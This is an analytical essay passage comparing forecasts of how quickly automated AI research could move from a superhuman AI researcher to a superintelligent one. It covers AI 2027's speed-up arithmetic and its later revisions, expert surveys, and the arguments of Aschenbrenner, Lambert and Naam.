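Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that going from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one would take about 19 years of research at the 2025 rate. They assume that it takes 10 years of research at that rate to build an AI equal to the median researcher and another five to equal the best, so total research grows by half. They also assume that each 50% increase in total research improves the AI by the same factor. The gap from the best researcher to a superintelligent one is twice as large as the gap from the median to the best, so closing it takes two such increases, from 15 years to 22.5 and then to about 34.

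This figure depends heavily on the five-year assumption. If going from the median researcher to the best took ten years, total research would have to double twice, from 20 years to 80, and the gap would be 60 years.

The 25-fold speed-up at the start of the gap comes mainly from faster work and more copies. If staff work 30 times as fast, they have a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of their own time. Based on informal polls, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this would cut progress per working hour to 22% of normal, so the company would progress about seven times as fast. They multiply this by three for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best. They then roughly halve the result because copies share the same blind spots.

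A second method starts from Forethought's five interviews and gives 24. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because both use the same factor of 2.5 for better staff. A third method gave 417, but this result was set aside because it felt too high.

The increase from 25 to 250 comes entirely from quality. The forecasters surveyed eight researchers and engineers, whose median answer was that better choice of experiments alone would make a company of top researchers 3.25 times as fast as a company of median ones. A superintelligent researcher is two such gaps above the best human, which gives a further speedup of about ten times (3.25 × 3.25).

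Nineteen years of work would take nine months at a constant speed-up of 25. But the AI improves along the way, so the speed-up rises steadily towards 250. The table divides the work into four equal parts of almost five years each.

| Part of the work | Speed-up during this part | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 25 to 44 times | 53 days |
| Second quarter | 44 to 79 times | 30 days |
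| Third quarter | 79 to 141 times | 17 days |
| Last quarter | 141 to 250 times | 9 days |

The total is 109 days, which matches the published median of 0.3 years. With 60 years of work instead of 19, the same calculation gives about 11 months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range runs from two weeks to 56 years.

They also asked professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch about this gap. The three who answered estimated it at 11.5 years of human work, less than Kokotajlo and Lifland did, but expected it to take a calendar year to cross. The forecasters presumably assumed much smaller speed-ups.

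The last row of the table is hard to believe. The AI would have to do almost five years' worth of research in nine days and already be benefiting from the results, even though a large training run can take three months.

### How the authors revised their forecast

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced this method with a model that estimates how quickly research taste improves. In AI 2027, each doubling of the speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before if only taste improves. A company whose first doubling took three months would need about six weeks for the third under the old assumptions and more than four months under the new ones.

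The difference comes mostly from a lower estimate of how fast AI's taste improves, based on how long AI took to cross the human range on other measures. In only 17% of the new model's simulations did taste improve at least as fast as in the old forecast. But the new model also lets computing power grow, which speeds progress when taste improves slowly. It still gives a 38% chance of going from superhuman coder to superintelligence within about a year, AI 2027's median.

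Lifland's personal forecast is somewhat faster than the model's. He gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within a year, and 60% within three years. His reasons include automated chip design and production, and the possibility that companies with plenty of AI labour will switch to research that needs fewer experiments. In the AXRP interview he put the median at two years and the 80th percentile at about ten. Both forecasts measure the time to superintelligence in every field, so the step to a much better AI researcher should be shorter.

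In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project began accounting for the time needed to train each new model, which made its forecast takeoff somewhat slower. One of its forecasters also set a six-month minimum in a quarter of the simulations, to allow for delays nobody had thought to include.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows mathematically that progress can't head towards infinity by a fixed date unless the time needed for each round of the improvement loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. If every generation needs at least a month of training, a company can have at most 12 generations a year, however good each one is. Progress could still be faster than exponential if each generation brought a larger improvement than the last.

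Other evidence led Lifland to raise slightly his estimates of how quickly AI's research taste improves and how far the best human researchers exceed the median. Early results from P-Zero Research suggest that Claude Opus 5 already matches human experts in research taste on tasks whose answers people can verify. But taste on such tasks may be the easiest kind to train, so it is a weak guide to how well an AI would choose a research programme.

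The AI Futures Project also compared AI 2027 with actual events and found that AI was progressing at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The speed-up of research lagged further behind the scenario than most other measures did. This comparison, like METR's later assessment of Anthropic, tests only the small speed-ups before the first milestone. Nobody has yet been able to test the 25-fold or 250-fold speed-ups.

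### What larger groups of experts expect

Surveys and forecasting panels also tend to focus on arrival dates, and the answers depend heavily on the wording. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median dates were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. The 69-year gap between answers to two similar-sounding questions is a reason to be careful with survey answers about the interval as well.

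In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events, how likely automated AI research was to cause rapid acceleration. They answered for several hypothetical sets of test results. This helps separate disagreement about what the test results will be from disagreement about what they would mean. The study was meant to find where experts disagree most, and 18 people are too few to represent the field.

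A larger panel run by the same institute was cautious about AI in general. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and AI did so in 2026.

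Forecasters who follow AI closely have made the same kind of mistake. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores its writer's January predictions. By early March, the prediction about AI's time horizon on software tasks already looked too conservative, and AI's results in mathematics later cast doubt on another. These errors concern how soon an ability arrives, so they don't show that forecasts for the step from human-level to superhuman research are too long. But they do make it unwise to assume that cautious forecasts are more likely to be right.

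### Aschenbrenner's decade in a year

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for a short interval in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Once AI could do the work of AI researchers, Aschenbrenner wrote, companies could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million researchers and make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. Algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year, so a decade of progress would make them roughly 100,000 times as efficient.

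This forecast relies mainly on running many fast copies of an AI that, at first, only has to match human researchers. Running that many copies now looks plausible, given Li and Bye's estimate of how many agents the world's new chips could support, although those chips belong to many companies.

It is less clear that so many workers would make research ten times as fast. In the equal-weights formula for combining labour and computing power, even unlimited labour can't produce a tenfold gain if the elasticity of substitution is below about 0.77. Aschenbrenner recognised the problem and expected automated researchers to get much more out of each experiment, so his argument again relies on an assumption about quality. The doubling at Anthropic is well short of tenfold, but people were still directing the research, so it doesn't refute a forecast about full automation.

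### Lambert's case for slower progress

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has helped train open language models, expects AI to speed up research without a fast takeoff. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, an April 2025 response to AI 2027, Lambert called that forecast's research speed-ups very unlikely. Better code and lower training loss are useful, but in Lambert's view major advances depend on intuition, close study of data and risky bets. AI companies were improving models at tasks they already knew how to measure, which might not help a model come up with the idea behind GPT-3 or the first reasoning models.

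Some of that post now looks wrong. Lambert wrote that AI's measured abilities were still improving but not accelerating. He also predicted that AI would not cause "seismic shifts" in particular fields within a few years, but mathematics has since had one. The post repeated a popular question about why AI had made no discoveries despite knowing so much, but AI had made discoveries by the end of 2026.

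*Lossy self-improvement*, a newer piece from Interconnects, accepts that AI is improving itself but argues that friction reduces the gains from each round. Lambert thinks a researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but only some people can make good use of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. More agents also produce more repetition, because similar models suggest similar solutions. Companies still have to decide who gets the chips, and they are unlikely to let AI freely use billions of dollars' worth of them.

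A human-level research AI could think of its own tasks, so human managers should no longer limit progress. Lambert expects AI managers to face a similar limit, because progress would still depend on the intuition of the best few researchers and the time experiments take. The forecast therefore assumes that AI labour will be abundant long before AI has the judgement to replace the best people.

Prime Intellect's August contest partly supports this, since the agents found no fundamentally new training method. But the best agents chose and checked experiments much better than the weaker ones, so judgement was also improving. If a human-level research AI had a competent researcher's judgement and kept improving at the same rate, Lambert's main obstacle would gradually disappear.

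### Naam's weak loop

The futurist and science-fiction writer Naam (2026) makes a more quantitative objection in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimating that the improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, even with fully automated research. In a loop with a fifth of the necessary strength, for example, a 10% improvement in AI would lead to a further 2%, then 0.4%, and so on, and the total would never exceed 12.5%.

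In his estimate, Naam assumes that better AI speeds up research only a little and that each further advance takes more resources. He calls for better data and admits that he could be wrong, since forecasters have often underestimated AI. One of his supporting claims, that there are no signs of acceleration, is hard to reconcile with METR's assessment, published about six weeks later. His main claim could still be right, because a company can double its pace with AI's help and still need more chips and staff to keep going.

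Data from partly automated research may also understate the loop's strength, because in Jones's model the last few tasks that AI takes over can matter more than all the earlier ones. But experiments would still take time once AI did all the research.

The wait could be short even if the loop is weak. The economics writer Noah Smith published Naam's essay with an introduction in which he argued that AI would soon be strongly superhuman at most things, with or without an intelligence explosion. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), he doubts that discussions of AI safety should centre on the explosion.

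Greenblatt's estimates give a rough idea of how long the step would take without one. If about 2.3 tenfold gains in effective compute separate a median researcher from a top one, AI 2027's superintelligent researcher would be about 4.6 tenfold gains beyond the best human. At the recent pace of a 15-fold gain each year, the step would take about four years, or about two if the pace doubled and stayed there. Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure of 19 years is much longer mainly because it accounts for diminishing returns and assumes no growth in computing power.

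The four-year figure depends on research taste improving with effective compute about as reliably as test scores have, and on companies continuing to buy far more chips every year. Lifland expects growth in computing power to slow a lot in the 2030s. If human-level research AI arrives after the slowdown, the step could take considerably longer.
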